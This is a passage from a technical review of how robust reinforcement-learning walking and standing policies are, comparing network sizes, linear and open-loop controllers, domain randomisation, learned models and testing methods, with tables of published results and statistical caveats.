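| Action noise | 0.4 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Environment noise | 0.2 | 3,134 | 3,225 |
| Environment noise | 0.4 | 2,529 | 2,660 |
| New physics | 0.2 | 3,229 | 2,985 |
| New physics | 0.4 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Policies trained with action noise earned more than twice the return of ordinary policies under noise twice as strong as any in training. On the undisturbed robot, the two groups scored almost the same (3,597 with noise training and 3,679 without).

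On Walker2d, training on varied physics gave no clear gain on new physics. Returns differed by 400 to 500 between seeds, so the apparent loss at the 0.2 level could be chance. There was also little to gain at that level, because the ordinary policies had kept 87 per cent of their return. On the other tasks, training on varied physics raised the average return under new physics, from 1,871 to 3,748 on HalfCheetah and from 7,014 to 8,174 on the double pendulum.

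Training with one disturbance sometimes helped policies withstand another. HalfCheetah policies trained with observation noise scored an average of 1,883 under action noise, compared with 773 after ordinary training. On the double pendulum, training with observation noise failed, and the average score under action noise was 301, compared with 2,111 after ordinary training.

These averages come from a score that Zhao and colleagues call the area under the curve. They test a policy at $N$ evenly spaced disturbance sizes and add up the returns, each multiplied by the step $\Delta\sigma$ between sizes:

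$$\text{AUC}(\pi) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Delta\sigma\, J_{\sigma_n}(\pi)$$

With a single pole, the highest possible return is 1,000 and the best AUC is 999.9, so the steps apparently add up to 1 and the AUC is an average return. The AUC depends on skill as well as robustness, since a faster robot also gets higher returns under mild disturbances.

No algorithm had the best average everywhere. TRPO beat PPO on Walker2d in every test except observation noise, and PPO won most of the tests with poles.

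### Sixteen units or sixty-four

The standard network has two hidden layers of 64 units, which gives 5,702 parameters for Walker2d. Zhao and colleagues also tried layers of 16 units, which reduce the total to 662. Another variant runs a linear policy alongside a network that supplies what the linear part can't. *Structured Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this design and reported that it withstood noise better than a plain 64-unit network. The table gives the average returns under two of the disturbances.

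| Task and disturbance | 64 units | 16 units | 64 units and linear part | 16 units and linear part | 64 units, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, action noise | 846 | 1,182 | 945 | 1,677 | 2,844 |
| Walker2d, new physics | 2,114 | 2,316 | 2,167 | 3,040 | 3,272 |
| Hopper, action noise | 609 | 994 | 551 | 1,061 | 891 |
| Hopper, new physics | 1,640 | 1,970 | 1,277 | 2,111 | 1,780 |
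| HalfCheetah, action noise | 773 | 1,099 | 771 | 986 | 1,317 |
| HalfCheetah, new physics | 1,871 | 3,035 | 2,478 | 2,730 | 2,678 |
| Double pendulum, action noise | 2,111 | 2,160 | 2,017 | 1,944 | 2,169 |
| Double pendulum, new physics | 7,014 | 8,032 | 8,007 | 7,844 | 7,437 |

The 16-unit network had a higher average than the 64-unit network in all 20 combinations of task and disturbance, though often by less than the variation between seeds. The same policies were used in all four tests on each task, so the comparisons amount to about five independent results. If size made no difference, the smaller network would have the higher average on all five tasks about once in 32 attempts. This is reasonable evidence that, for this algorithm and amount of training, 16 units were enough and 64 were somewhat worse. It doesn't show why, since the smaller networks may have been less brittle or may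 have learned better gaits in four million steps.

An entropy bonus raised the average in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Its largest effect was on Walker2d under action noise, where the return more than tripled. This fits the theory that a policy trained with randomness in its own actions can tolerate some randomness from other sources. Adversarial noise in the observations helped in only seven comparisons and badly hurt performance on the single pendulum.

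### Larger networks

Other experiments favour larger networks. *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019) trained controllers for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Networks with two layers of 256 units learned much faster than those with 64 or 32, and their results varied less. The paper takes the larger variation as a sign that the small policies were not robust to noise, but a test with noise would provide stronger evidence.

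In the Cassie experiments, the researchers also trained a large network and then taught a much smaller one to copy its actions. The smaller network was about as robust. A small network can therefore represent a robust policy that would have been hard to find by training that network directly with reinforcement learning.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) tested the effect of network width more directly, with several policies learning together. Training penalised policies whose actions changed a lot after a small change in their observations. The researchers adjusted the penalty so that networks with 32, 64, 128 and 256 units did equally well under a slight disturbance. As the disturbance grew, the performance of the two narrower networks fell much more than that of the two wider ones, which did about equally well. Matching the networks under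 a slight disturbance removes the ambiguity in the AUC, but the policies weren't controlling walking robots.

The results may disagree because extra units help when training demands varied behaviour but otherwise leave more room for arbitrary behaviour. The 16-unit and 64-unit networks trained on one robot with fixed physics, whereas the penalty in the multi-agent experiment gave the wide networks more to learn. Training both sizes with and without varied physics could test this explanation.

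Today's humanoid controllers are thousands of times larger than either. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 1.2, 16 and 42 million parameters to make a Unitree G1 robot copy recorded human movements. On kinds of movement absent from training, the smallest network succeeded 98.0 per cent of the time and the largest 99.6 per cent, which is four-fifths fewer failures. But the test ran in the same kind of simulator as the training, so it measures how well the robot follows unfamiliar commands, not how well it copes with an unfamiliar body. *SONIC* also demonstrates the robot withstanding strong external disturbances, but does not compare network sizes on them.

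In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed the physics by training policies in one simulator, Isaac Lab, and testing them in another, MuJoCo. They compared ordinary networks with transformers, an architecture that relates each moment of the robot's recent history to the others. A medium-sized transformer matched or outperformed a much larger ordinary network. Increasing the transformer's size further brought diminishing returns, and for some types of command the results levelled off early. All the networks had trained with varied friction and hand weight, and with random pushes.

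The range of movements in the training data made a clearer difference. Performance barely improved when Zeng and colleagues added more recordings of the kinds of movement they already had, but adding new kinds helped substantially on recordings from sources not used in training.

Werner, Yang and Ames (2025), in *Architecture Is All You Need*, also give network size a minor role. Their controller for the G1 has a fast part that keeps the robot balanced and a compact, slower part that processes what it sees. It managed stairs and ledges where policies trained in a single stage failed. They attribute this to the separation of fast and slow decisions. However, the controller also learned to balance before it learned to use vision, so the order of training may explain some of its success.

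Very large networks work well in these results when their training is broad, so it is unlikely that size alone makes a policy brittle. But none of the results shows that a 42-million-parameter network is more robust to a push or a heavy load than a small one with the same training.

### Linear policies with a network's score

Adding a linear part to the 64-unit network raised the average in only 11 of the 20 comparisons, and adding one to the 16-unit network raised it in only 10. None of the variants was purely linear, so the comparisons don't directly test whether a linear policy's rigidity makes it safer.

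In a harder test, described in *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write controllers for MuJoCo robots without using neural networks, and graded the controllers on starting states the models had not seen. On Hopper and Walker2d, the controllers that matched a network's score were linear policies with a clock added to time the gait. The models found the weights with search programs they wrote themselves.

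On Walker2d, the best of these linear policies scored 5,265 and a network trained with TD3 scored 4,701. On Hopper, they scored 3,450 and 3,532 respectively. Wei and colleagues then changed the physics in four ways, such as by weakening the motors. The linear policies collapsed under almost every change. The networks were also brittle. The TD3 walker fell when its motors lost 20 per cent of their strength, and the TD3 hopper never stayed up under two of the four changes.

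A slower walker, controlled by a version of SIMBICON, survived all four and earned 69 per cent of the TD3 network's return. SIMBICON is an older hand-designed method that moves the legs through a short cycle of target poses and shifts the swinging leg to keep the body balanced. It also has few adjustable numbers, but that balance rule is built in. A search for the highest return keeps any matrix that makes the walker run fast under the standard physics, whether or not it can correct the walker's balance.

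A linear form is therefore no protection in itself, which agrees with Rajeswaran and colleagues' results.

### A policy that ignores the state

An open-loop policy computes its commands from the time alone. For locomotion, it can give every joint $i$ an oscillator that sets a target angle:

$$q_i^{\text{des}}(t) = a_i \sin\big(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\big) + b_i$$

The amplitude $a_i$ sets how far the joint swings, $b_i$ the angle it swings around, and $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed during half of the cycle and at another during the other half, so that a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. A joint controller then turns the target into a torque:

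$$\tau_i = k_p\,(q_i^{\text{des}} - q_i) - k_d\,\dot q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the actual joint angle, and the constants $k_p$ and $k_d$ act like a spring and a damper, so the robot still gets feedback about its joints, but none about its tilt, height or heading.

A dozen or so numbers are typically enough to define a simple policy. The one for Hopper has three amplitudes, two phase shifts and two speeds to adjust, with the offsets fixed at zero. Swimmer needs even fewer. Its policy, which scores 356, swings both joints by one radian 0.62 times a second, with the second joint a twentieth of a cycle behind the first.

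An evolution strategy found the values for five robots by trying 30 sets of numbers at a time. The table compares its average returns with those of two standard methods.

| Robot | SAC | PPO | Oscillators | Oscillators, three times the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 | 2,500 |
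| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 | 2,130 |

(PPO's results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical down to the margin of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake.)

The oscillators score close to PPO overall, and SAC scores higher than the oscillators on every robot except Swimmer. A robot that stands still scores about 1,000 on Walker2d and Ant, so the oscillators' results there are less impressive than they look.

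In experiments that removed parts of the formula, the effect depended on the robot. Without phase shifts, Swimmer goes backwards and scores −82. With a single speed for the whole cycle, Hopper's score drops from 1,241 to 986 and Walker2d's from 1,508 to 1,140, while the scores of Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant don't fall.

Noise or a failed sensor can't change the oscillators' commands, because the policy uses no observations. The networks performed worse in both cases. The joint controller needs the joint angles, but the simulation gives it exact values, so on a real robot the oscillators would be immune only to noise or failure in the other sensors.

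The oscillators do, however, lose performance when an external force pushes the robot, and after a fall they continue the same rhythm on the ground. In the earlier example of the leaning robot, if the controller's force doesn't depend on the lean, any difference between two starting positions grows by 20 per cent per step, whatever the force is. An open-loop gait can last only if the body and its contact with the surroundings shrink small errors. Water does this for Swimmer, and HalfCheetah's episodes don't end when it falls.

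The oscillators kept more of their speed than SAC when moved from simulation to a real four-legged robot with elastic joints. SAC fell from 0.81 metres per second to 0.04, a loss of 95 per cent, while the oscillators fell from 0.55 to 0.36, a loss of about a third. SAC policies are usually prepared for a real robot by varying the physics during training, but that wasn't done here. The move changed both the sensors and the physics, so it's unclear how much of the oscillators' advantage came from ignoring the sensors.

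There is strong evidence that policies without feedback withstand sensor faults better than policies with feedback, since they do not use sensor readings. The evidence that they also withstand changed physics better is only suggestive, because it comes from one robot. For pushes, the evidence suggests that they do worse.

### Predictable movement

A policy can keep its feedback and still move in a regular, almost open-loop way. You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, trained full neural networks to do this, by adding a bonus for episodes in which the states and actions predict one another. For a sequence of random quantities $x_1, \dots, x_n$, total correlation is

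$$\mathcal{C}(x_1; \dots; x_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x_1, \dots, x_n)}{p(x_1)\cdots p(x_n)}\right]$$

Total correlation measures how much less information it takes to describe the whole sequence together than to describe it one item at a time. If two actions are each left or right with equal probability, their total correlation is zero when they are independent and $\log 2$, or about 0.69, when the second always repeats the first.

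The exact quantity is too hard to compute for a robot, so the algorithm uses a lower bound. Two extra networks use what came before to predict the next action and a learned, compressed form of the next state. The policy gets more reward when their predictions are good. The resulting movements are more periodic, and recordings of them compress into smaller files.

The method mostly scored at least as well as SAC, on which it builds, on eight DeepMind Control Suite tasks with 20 seeds each. It averaged 933 to SAC's 683 on Hopper Stand and 874 to SAC's 811 on Cheetah Run. The two were level on Walker Stand. The method also averaged higher than SAC under observation noise, action noise and small changes in body mass.

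Part of that lead carries over from the higher scores without disturbance. A further experiment on Walker Stand avoids this problem. You et al. varied how strongly training favoured predictable movement. A stronger preference made the policy more tolerant of noise and of changes in the dynamics, while its score without disturbance stayed the same.

### Does a higher score mean less robustness?

Zhao and colleagues suspected that it often does. For each task and disturbance, they computed the correlation between training return and test AUC across seven variants of PPO. A negative correlation means that variants with higher training returns tended to do worse under disturbance.

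| Task | Observation noise | Action noise | Environment noise | New physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | −0.76 | −0.72 | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| Hopper | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.95 | −0.84 | −0.05 | −0.48 |
| Single pendulum | −0.13 | −0.58 | −0.67 | −0.63 |
| Double pendulum | −0.03 | −0.73 | +0.03 | +0.32 |

Eighteen of the 20 correlations are negative, but each is based on only seven points. With seven points, two unrelated quantities show a correlation stronger than 0.75, positive or negative, about once in 20 attempts, and only three of the 20 are that strong. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to −0.96 for Walker2d's −0.76, and from −0.57 to +0.87 for the double pendulum's +0.32. The four correlations in each row also share the same training returns, so they aren't independent of one another.

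(The HalfCheetah row may contain an error. In the published results for environment noise, two of its entries repeat Hopper's exactly.)

A more serious problem is that some variants trained under disturbance, which directly lowers the training return. The published results cover eight variants of PPO, three of which trained with varied physics, observation noise or adversarial noise. Any seven of the eight include at least two of those three. On Walker2d, observation noise cut the training return from 3,129 to 1,424, but the same policies scored 3,683 when the noise was switched off, almost the same as the ordinary ones. Their low training return and good robustness push the correlation down, even though they were no worse at walking.

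The AUC has the opposite bias, because it is higher for generally more skilled policies and so should tend to rise with the training return. The published figures don't show how far the two biases cancel. A fairer comparison would use each policy's return on the undisturbed task instead of its training return.

When PPO was trained on Walker2d, the training return and the AUC rose together at first, but later the return kept rising while the AUC fell. This is a better reason to distrust high training scores, because the algorithm, network and task stayed the same, so differences between variants can't explain the result. It is a single example, but it suggests that stopping training early might produce a more robust walker.

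Policies with high scores can also differ greatly in how they fail. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026) compared five methods based on PPO on a simulated Unitree G1. When commands reached the motors late, the two highest-scoring policies stayed upright in only about a quarter of the episodes. In another task, where a robot arm had to open a drawer, two methods performed equally well, but one stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84 per cent of episodes and the other in none.

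A policy can become more robust without scoring lower. Lan and colleagues' practice from old states made policies far better at taking over from one another without lowering their return. The humanoid controllers in Wei and colleagues' benchmark show that this is also possible with changed physics and pushes. When the task required only speed and a high return, the SIMBICON controllers that met it fell once the motors were weaker or something pushed the robot. When the task also required robustness, two of nine attempts produced SIMBICON controllers that passed. The better one scored 6,027, above the 5,579 of a SAC network, and a controller of this kind kept walking in more than 94 per cent of episodes under every change, including a push of 75 newtons.

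So the same kind of controller was brittle or robust depending on what its designer had to achieve. SAC trained with varied physics and pushes failed that combined test. With pushes of 100 newtons, the order reversed. A SAC network that had also trained with noise and delays passed in 95 per cent of episodes, compared with 67.5 per cent for the best hand-structured controller. Each network in this comparison was trained only once, so another seed might change the ranking.

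## What has made walking policies hold up on real robots?

A physical robot differs from its simulated model in many small ways. Its parts are slightly heavier or lighter, its motors respond late, and somebody may bump into it. Learning on the robot could take tens of thousands of falls, so researchers usually train the policy in a simulation that they deliberately vary, then run the policy on the robot without further training.

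### A training recipe and its ranges

In *Booster Gym*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a recipe for training humanoids to walk. They vary the simulated robot's masses, the stiffness and friction of its joints, the delay between sensing and acting, and the ground. They also kick the robot (a sudden change of velocity) and push it (a force that lasts longer).

The table gives exact ranges for two other humanoids. Cha and colleagues used theirs as the ordinary domain randomisation when training TOCABI to walk. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) trained a Unitree G1 to stand up. The last column lists the weakness of benchmark policies, or the gap in their training, that each item addresses.

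| Varied in training | TOCABI, walking | G1, standing up | Weakness or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | every part 0.6–1.4 times default | trunk −2 to +5 kg, other parts 0.8–1.2 times default | Hoppers fell at slightly different torso masses |
| Centre of mass | ±3 cm | ±12 cm horizontally, ±8 cm vertically | the body never changed |
| Friction | 0.6–1.4 times default | coefficient 0.1–1 | gaits fitted one pair of feet on one floor |
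| Motor strength | 0.8–1.2 times default | 0.9–1.1 times default | a walker fell with motors 20% weaker |
| Delay | 0–10 ms | 0–100 ms | the tasks had no delay |
| Pushes | up to 0.5 m/s, every 4 s | – | small pushes knocked walkers over |
| Starting pose | – | lying or leaning, with joint angles varied by 10% and a further ±0.1 rad | fallen walkers stayed down |
| Ground | – | floor, platforms, slopes, walls | the floor was always flat |

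(Huang and colleagues print the lower limit for the G1's other parts as −0.8, evidently a misprint for 0.8.)

The G1's policy acts 50 times per second, so a command delayed by 100 milliseconds takes effect five decisions late. Wang and colleagues measured the delay on their robot, the Booster T1, and found that a joint began to move 9 to 12 milliseconds after a command, so they trained with delays of 0 to 20 milliseconds.

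Some policies also receive a short history, because the present state alone doesn't reveal the robot's mass. Huang and colleagues add the previous five states, which reflect how the body responded to earlier commands. In simulated tests with disturbances, a version with almost no history did poorly. Ordinary walking may not require this history, since Wang and colleagues give their policy no past information except its previous action.

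Both walking recipes still use early termination, so these policies can practise recovering from a stumble but not getting up from the ground. Wang and colleagues showed the physical T1 walking on grass, soil and a 10-degree slope, and regaining its gait within a few steps of being hit by a 10-kilogram ball. These demonstrations don't include a count of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

### Getting up from arbitrary poses

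At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency, robots fell in 26 of 46 trials and needed human help after 25 of those falls. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* cites these figures as a reason to train recovery separately. Its starting states come from a simulation in which a G1 humanoid, lying down with random joint angles, drops from half a metre and settles for 10 seconds. This produced 20,000 poses on the back and 20,000 on the front, half for training and half for testing.

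The test poses are therefore new samples from the training distribution, not poses from real falls.

Training has two stages because the easiest way to get up is too violent for a real robot. The first policy starts from one standard pose, with few limits on speed or force, and gets up in less than a second. A second policy then learns to imitate that motion, slowed to 8 seconds, from varied poses and under varied ground conditions and physics. A robot lying on its front uses one policy to roll over and a separate one to get up.

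Huang and colleagues train in a single stage and help the robot stand up at first. Once its trunk is nearly vertical, an upward force of 200 newtons supports almost three-fifths of its weight. The force drops by 20 newtons whenever the head reaches the target height by the end of an episode, until no force remains. Without this help, the robot learned to stand up only from the platforms, where it starts partly supported. Practice from varied starts doesn't guarantee that a policy will find a movement that works.

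The real G1 stood up in all 20 trials, five each from lying on the floor, being supported by a platform, leaning against a wall, and lying on a slope. A policy trained without one smoothness penalty, which discourages large changes in action between neighbouring states, succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and never on the slope. Both policies were trained with the same random physics and starting poses, so this randomization alone was not enough to make the robot stand up reliably.

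They also loaded the robot and, separately, switched off its motor torque at random moments. Each setting had three trials.

| Disturbance on the real G1 | Successes |
|---|---|
| Load of 4, 6, 8 or 10 kg | 3 of 3 each time |
| Load of 12 kg | 2 of 3 |
| Torque missing 5, 10 or 15% of the time | 3 of 3 each time |
| Torque missing 20% of the time | 0 of 3 |

Training added at most 5 kilograms to the trunk, but the policy also handled larger loads well. It tolerated some missing torque, then failed abruptly as the shortfall grew.

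The robot stood up outdoors on grass and stone and while leaning against a tree. These were again demonstrations, and some outdoor attempts failed, for example when a robot rising from a seat hit something nearby. Training the policy to stand up both from its back and from its front also made it worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to interference between the two kinds of experience.

### Random torques that depend on the state

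In Huang and colleagues' recordings, the real joints moved at noticeably different speeds from the simulated ones, which suggests that the simulator got the motors' torques wrong. The random networks of Cha and colleagues are meant for errors of this kind. They work in three steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws random weights for a network with two hidden layers of 32 units.
2. At every step, this network receives the robot's state, including quantities that only the simulator can measure exactly, and outputs a disturbance for every joint and a force on the body.
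3. The simulator adds these to the motor torques, and the policy trains on the resulting motion.

The disturbance is

$$\tau_\phi = \sigma_{\lim} \tanh\big(\mathrm{MLP}_\phi(\hat o)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the random weights, $\hat o$ the rescaled state and $\sigma_{\lim}$ the largest disturbance allowed: 50 newton-metres at a joint and 80 newtons on the body. The program keeps the weights fixed for the whole episode, so the same state always brings the same disturbance, as it would with a real spring or a worn gear. Half of the simulated robots receive no disturbance, because otherwise the policy doesn't learn a proper gait.

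The researchers compared this with ordinary domain randomisation and with an older method that injects random torques regardless of the state. The table shows average speeds in MuJoCo when the commanded speed was 0.8 metres per second.

| Training | Standard robot | Joint damping and friction at the limits of the training range | Springs in the joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
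| Torques independent of the state | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Torques from random networks | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The drop to 0.00 is smaller than it looks, because the policy with domain randomisation was already walking at about half the commanded speed on the standard robot. (That figure is hard to reconcile with the typical error of 0.20 metres per second that the paper reports for this training on the same robot.) The second row is a better comparison, because those policies walked nearly as fast as the new ones until the springs were added, then almost stopped. A spring pulls harder the further a joint moves, and a torque that doesn't depend on the robot's state can't reproduce that.

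The new method also has limits. The springs had a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian, so their torque exceeded the largest disturbance used in training once a joint was more than 0.2 radians (11 degrees) from rest. The robot still walked, but at less than half the commanded speed.

These results came from simulation. On the real TOCABI, policies from all three methods followed commands on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. Cha and colleagues then fitted different feet, each 3 kilograms heavier, added extra batteries, and had the robot walk over a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick. They tested three separately trained policies per method. All three policies trained with domain randomisation fell, the older torque method gave mixed results, and all three trained with random networks crossed the mat. The mat was at most 2 metres long, so crossing it at the commanded speed would take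 only about 5 seconds.

### Retraining in a learned model of the robot

The method in *Beyond Domain Randomization* retrains a policy after the robot or the ground has changed. The robot is the TRON 1, which has two legs and balances on point feet. The initial policy trains with loads of −1 to 3 kilograms and friction coefficients of 0.4 to 1.2. During this training, a transformer learns to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and actions. When the robot faces a new condition, such as a 15-kilogram load,

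1. researchers record about 30 minutes of movement under that condition, using 20 policies from different stages of the earlier training,
2. the program adjusts the transformer to the recordings, and
3. the policy trains further on motions that the transformer predicts, with no simulator and no robot.

The variety of the recordings matters because a model can be badly wrong about movements it has no data on. In one simulated case, a model trained on data from a single policy predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy fell immediately. With the same amount of data, fine-tuned policies reached a normalised return of 0.15 when the data came from one policy, 0.42 from 50 and 0.90 from 320.

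The method also uses several output networks to predict each next state and subtracts a penalty when their predictions disagree. Without the penalty, success on a slippery floor fell from 94 to 78 per cent. Predictions run for only 100 steps (2 seconds) because errors accumulate. With 1,000 steps, success on the slippery floor was 13 per cent.

The next table compares success rates in MuJoCo, averaged over three training runs. The wide ranges include both test conditions, with loads up to 20 kilograms and friction down to 0.05.

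| Training | 15 kg load | Friction of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Wide ranges, with a memory of recent observations | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator refitted to the recordings | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model | 97% | 99% |

Under the heavy load, the policy trained on wide ranges stayed stable by walking on its knees. The task was to walk upright, so the paper counts this as a failure, which explains the zeros. Walking on its knees is an extreme case of the conservative behaviour that wide ranges can cause. Giving the policy memory while keeping the same wide ranges removed most of the problem, which suggests that its main difficulty was having to use one gait for every load.

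Refitting the simulator worked as well as the learned model when the change was an added load, since mass is already a simulator parameter. Refitting failed on the slippery floor because it estimated the friction as 0.89 instead of 0.25.

On the real robot, the adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on an oiled plastic sheet. The original policy failed every trial under both conditions. Four out of five is compatible with a true success rate between about 28 and 99 per cent. There was no real-robot comparison with memory or with a refitted simulator. The method also requires half an hour of data from a condition in which the standard policy falls, and the paper leaves safer data collection to future work.

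### Is randomisation needed at all?

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, argued that randomisation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. They trained a four-legged Unitree Laikago to trot and pace with fixed physics, and both gaits worked on the real robot. It stayed upright with an extra 10 kilograms while trotting and 8 while pacing, and with command delays of up to 16 milliseconds.

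They then investigated why an earlier project with the same robot had needed further adaptation on the hardware. That project had given the policy no estimate of the body's velocity and had used stiff joints, whose controllers pulled hard towards their target angles. For each design, the table shows the largest disturbance under which the simulated robot kept its balance for 10 seconds, averaged over three policies.

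| Gait and design | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, standard | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | works |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | fails |
| The same, randomised | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | fails |
| Trot, standard | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | works |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | fails |
| The same, randomised | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | fails |

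Training with random masses, inertias, joint stiffness and delays greatly improved tolerance for delay, but it did not fix the problems caused by leaving out a velocity estimate or using stiff joints. Without a velocity estimate, the pacing robot couldn't control its sideways drift and often fell over, even after training with sideways pushes. With stiff joints, the robot coped badly when a foot landed earlier or later than expected. Softer joints yield, so the policy in effect chooses forces instead of positions.

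Xie and colleagues show that this robot could walk without randomisation and that randomisation couldn't make up for a bad design, but not that it adds nothing to a good one. The randomised policies in the table all have one of the two faulty designs. For the standard design with full randomisation, they report only that its top trotting speed dropped from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. When they randomised only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, the tolerated delay rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, in simulation and on the robot.

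The Laikago was also a favourable case because it has four legs, its maker knew the body's mass to within about 5 per cent, and its real delay was under 4 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues expected larger gaps between simulation and reality for other robots and for running and jumping. Huang and colleagues examined each varied quantity on the two-legged G1 and found that randomisation significantly narrowed the gap, and that the centre of mass was particularly important.

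*Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision* (Yan, Egle and colleagues, 2026) tested a conventional controller in simulation on Kangaroo, a two-legged robot. The controller computes its torques from one fixed model of the robot. Its success rate was 100, 90, 50 and 10 per cent at four increasing levels of model error and sensor noise. At the highest level, body masses could be 14 per cent too low or 35 per cent too high. A learned policy that corrected the controller's torques, and had trained with still larger errors, succeeded every time. The runs lasted only five seconds. The comparison also did not include a policy trained without randomisation, so it can't show that randomisation was necessary.

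The same study supports the other half of the 2020 claim. Yan and colleagues also trained a correcting policy with full randomisation, rewarding it for matching the torques of a second controller that had access to the true masses, delays and sensor values. This succeeded in 10 per cent of runs on Kangaroo and in none on two other robots. Training worked on all three robots once the updates also moved the policy directly towards the second controller's torques, as in supervised learning.

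The TOCABI policies that crossed the gym mat had trained with random delays but with fixed masses and friction, so varying the physical parameters was not necessary. They did, however, face a different disturbance in every episode. No humanoid result here shows that a policy trained without any such variety would hold up, though the Laikago result is weak evidence that one would.

Xie and colleagues recommend finding out in simulation which errors make the policy fail and randomising only those. This advice has held up better than their headline claim. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they measured the delay before choosing a range over which to randomise it.

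### Rewarding a return to the gait

The methods described so far change what the robot encounters in training or what it observes. *CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward instead, using an idea from control theory, the control Lyapunov function, which is a measure of error that some available action can always reduce.

A planner first produces a reference gait for the commanded speed. Let $\eta$ be the list of differences between the robot's positions and velocities and those of the reference. The function combines them into one number, which is zero only when the robot follows the reference exactly:

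$$V = \eta^\top P\,\eta, \qquad \text{with the requirement} \qquad \dot V \le -\lambda V$$

The matrix $P$ weights the errors, $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly $V$ has to shrink. One part of the reward is high when $V$ is small, and another penalises the policy when $V$ shrinks too slowly. Suppose $V = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ per second, and the policy acts every 0.02 seconds. $V$ then has to drop to 0.96 or less by the next action. A robot on its way to 0.90 avoids the penalty and one on its way to 1.05 doesn't, but a reward based only on the present error would be the same for both.

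This addresses the problem with the leaning robot, where a policy that barely corrected its lean earned almost the same return as one that corrected it at once. But if $V$ is the square of the lean, the penalty for a given rate of correction is proportional to $V$, so it is tiny when the robot is almost upright and matters only if training also produces large errors. Li and colleagues trained all their policies with random masses, friction and centres of mass, and with sudden changes of velocity.

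When 8 kilograms were added to the torso of a simulated G1, which weighs about 35 kilograms, policies trained this way stayed closer to the commanded speed than a baseline with a conventional, hand-tuned reward. Their speeds also varied less than the baseline's when the torso's centre of mass was moved to 50 random positions, up to 5 centimetres away in each horizontal direction.

In tests on the real G1, the robot carried 1.765 or 3.55 kilograms in a backpack while motion-capture cameras measured its speed. With the new policy, its speed hardly changed. The baseline followed its commands much less accurately, and with the heavier load it drifted off the course and hit a table. In a single outdoor demonstration, the new policy also walked a quarter of a mile without falling.

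The reference gait alone might explain most of the robustness to the backpack, because the baseline lacked both the gait and the Lyapunov condition. Li and colleagues also trained one policy with the reference gait but without the requirement that $V$ shrink. In simulation it followed the commanded speed slightly less accurately than the full version, but they did not test it with added mass.

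## How should a policy be tested for brittleness?

A thrown ball, a loaded backpack and a soft gym mat all disturb a walking robot, but results from such different tests are hard to compare. A simulator allows much more precision, because a researcher can set every mass and force exactly. To find out how Walker2d policies cope with a heavier or lighter torso, for example, one could

1. name the change: a new torso mass, which stays the same for the whole episode;
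2. state its size in physical units: the torso normally weighs about 3.5 kilograms, and the test masses run from 1.75 to 7;
3. train ten policies with different random seeds, freeze them, and start the test episodes from seeds that training never used;
4. run each policy for 100 episodes at each of nine masses, every one 19 per cent heavier than the last;
5. repeat the test with friction and motor strength varying at the same time; and
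6. plot the mean return against the mass, together with the mean of the worst tenth of episodes and the return of a reference policy.

### Naming the change and its size

Chen and colleagues define each disturbance by where it enters (such as the observations or the dynamics), which quantity it changes, how the program generates it, how large it is, how often the program draws a new value, and which random seed it uses. How often the value changes is easy to leave out, but it matters a good deal because friction that changes at every step partly averages out over a stride, while one low value drawn at the start makes the floor slippery for the whole episode.

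A test should give the size of each change in units, because a label like "easy" can cover very different sizes. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presents a collection of perturbed tasks called the Real-World RL suite. In its easy setting, the walker's thighs are at most 11 per cent longer than normal, but the humanoid's joint damping is six to eight times the listed default.

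### Pushes as changes in velocity

A force in newtons says little about how hard a push is, because its effect also depends on how long it lasts and how heavy the robot is. If nothing else acts on the robot, a force $F$ lasting for a time $\Delta t$ changes the velocity of a robot of mass $m$ by

$$\Delta v = \frac{F\,\Delta t}{m}$$

A push of 20 newtons for half a second changes the velocity of a 10-kilogram robot by 20 × 0.5 / 10 = 1 metre per second. A push of 100 newtons for a tenth of a second has the same effect. Either push would change the velocity of a 40-kilogram robot by 0.25 metres per second.

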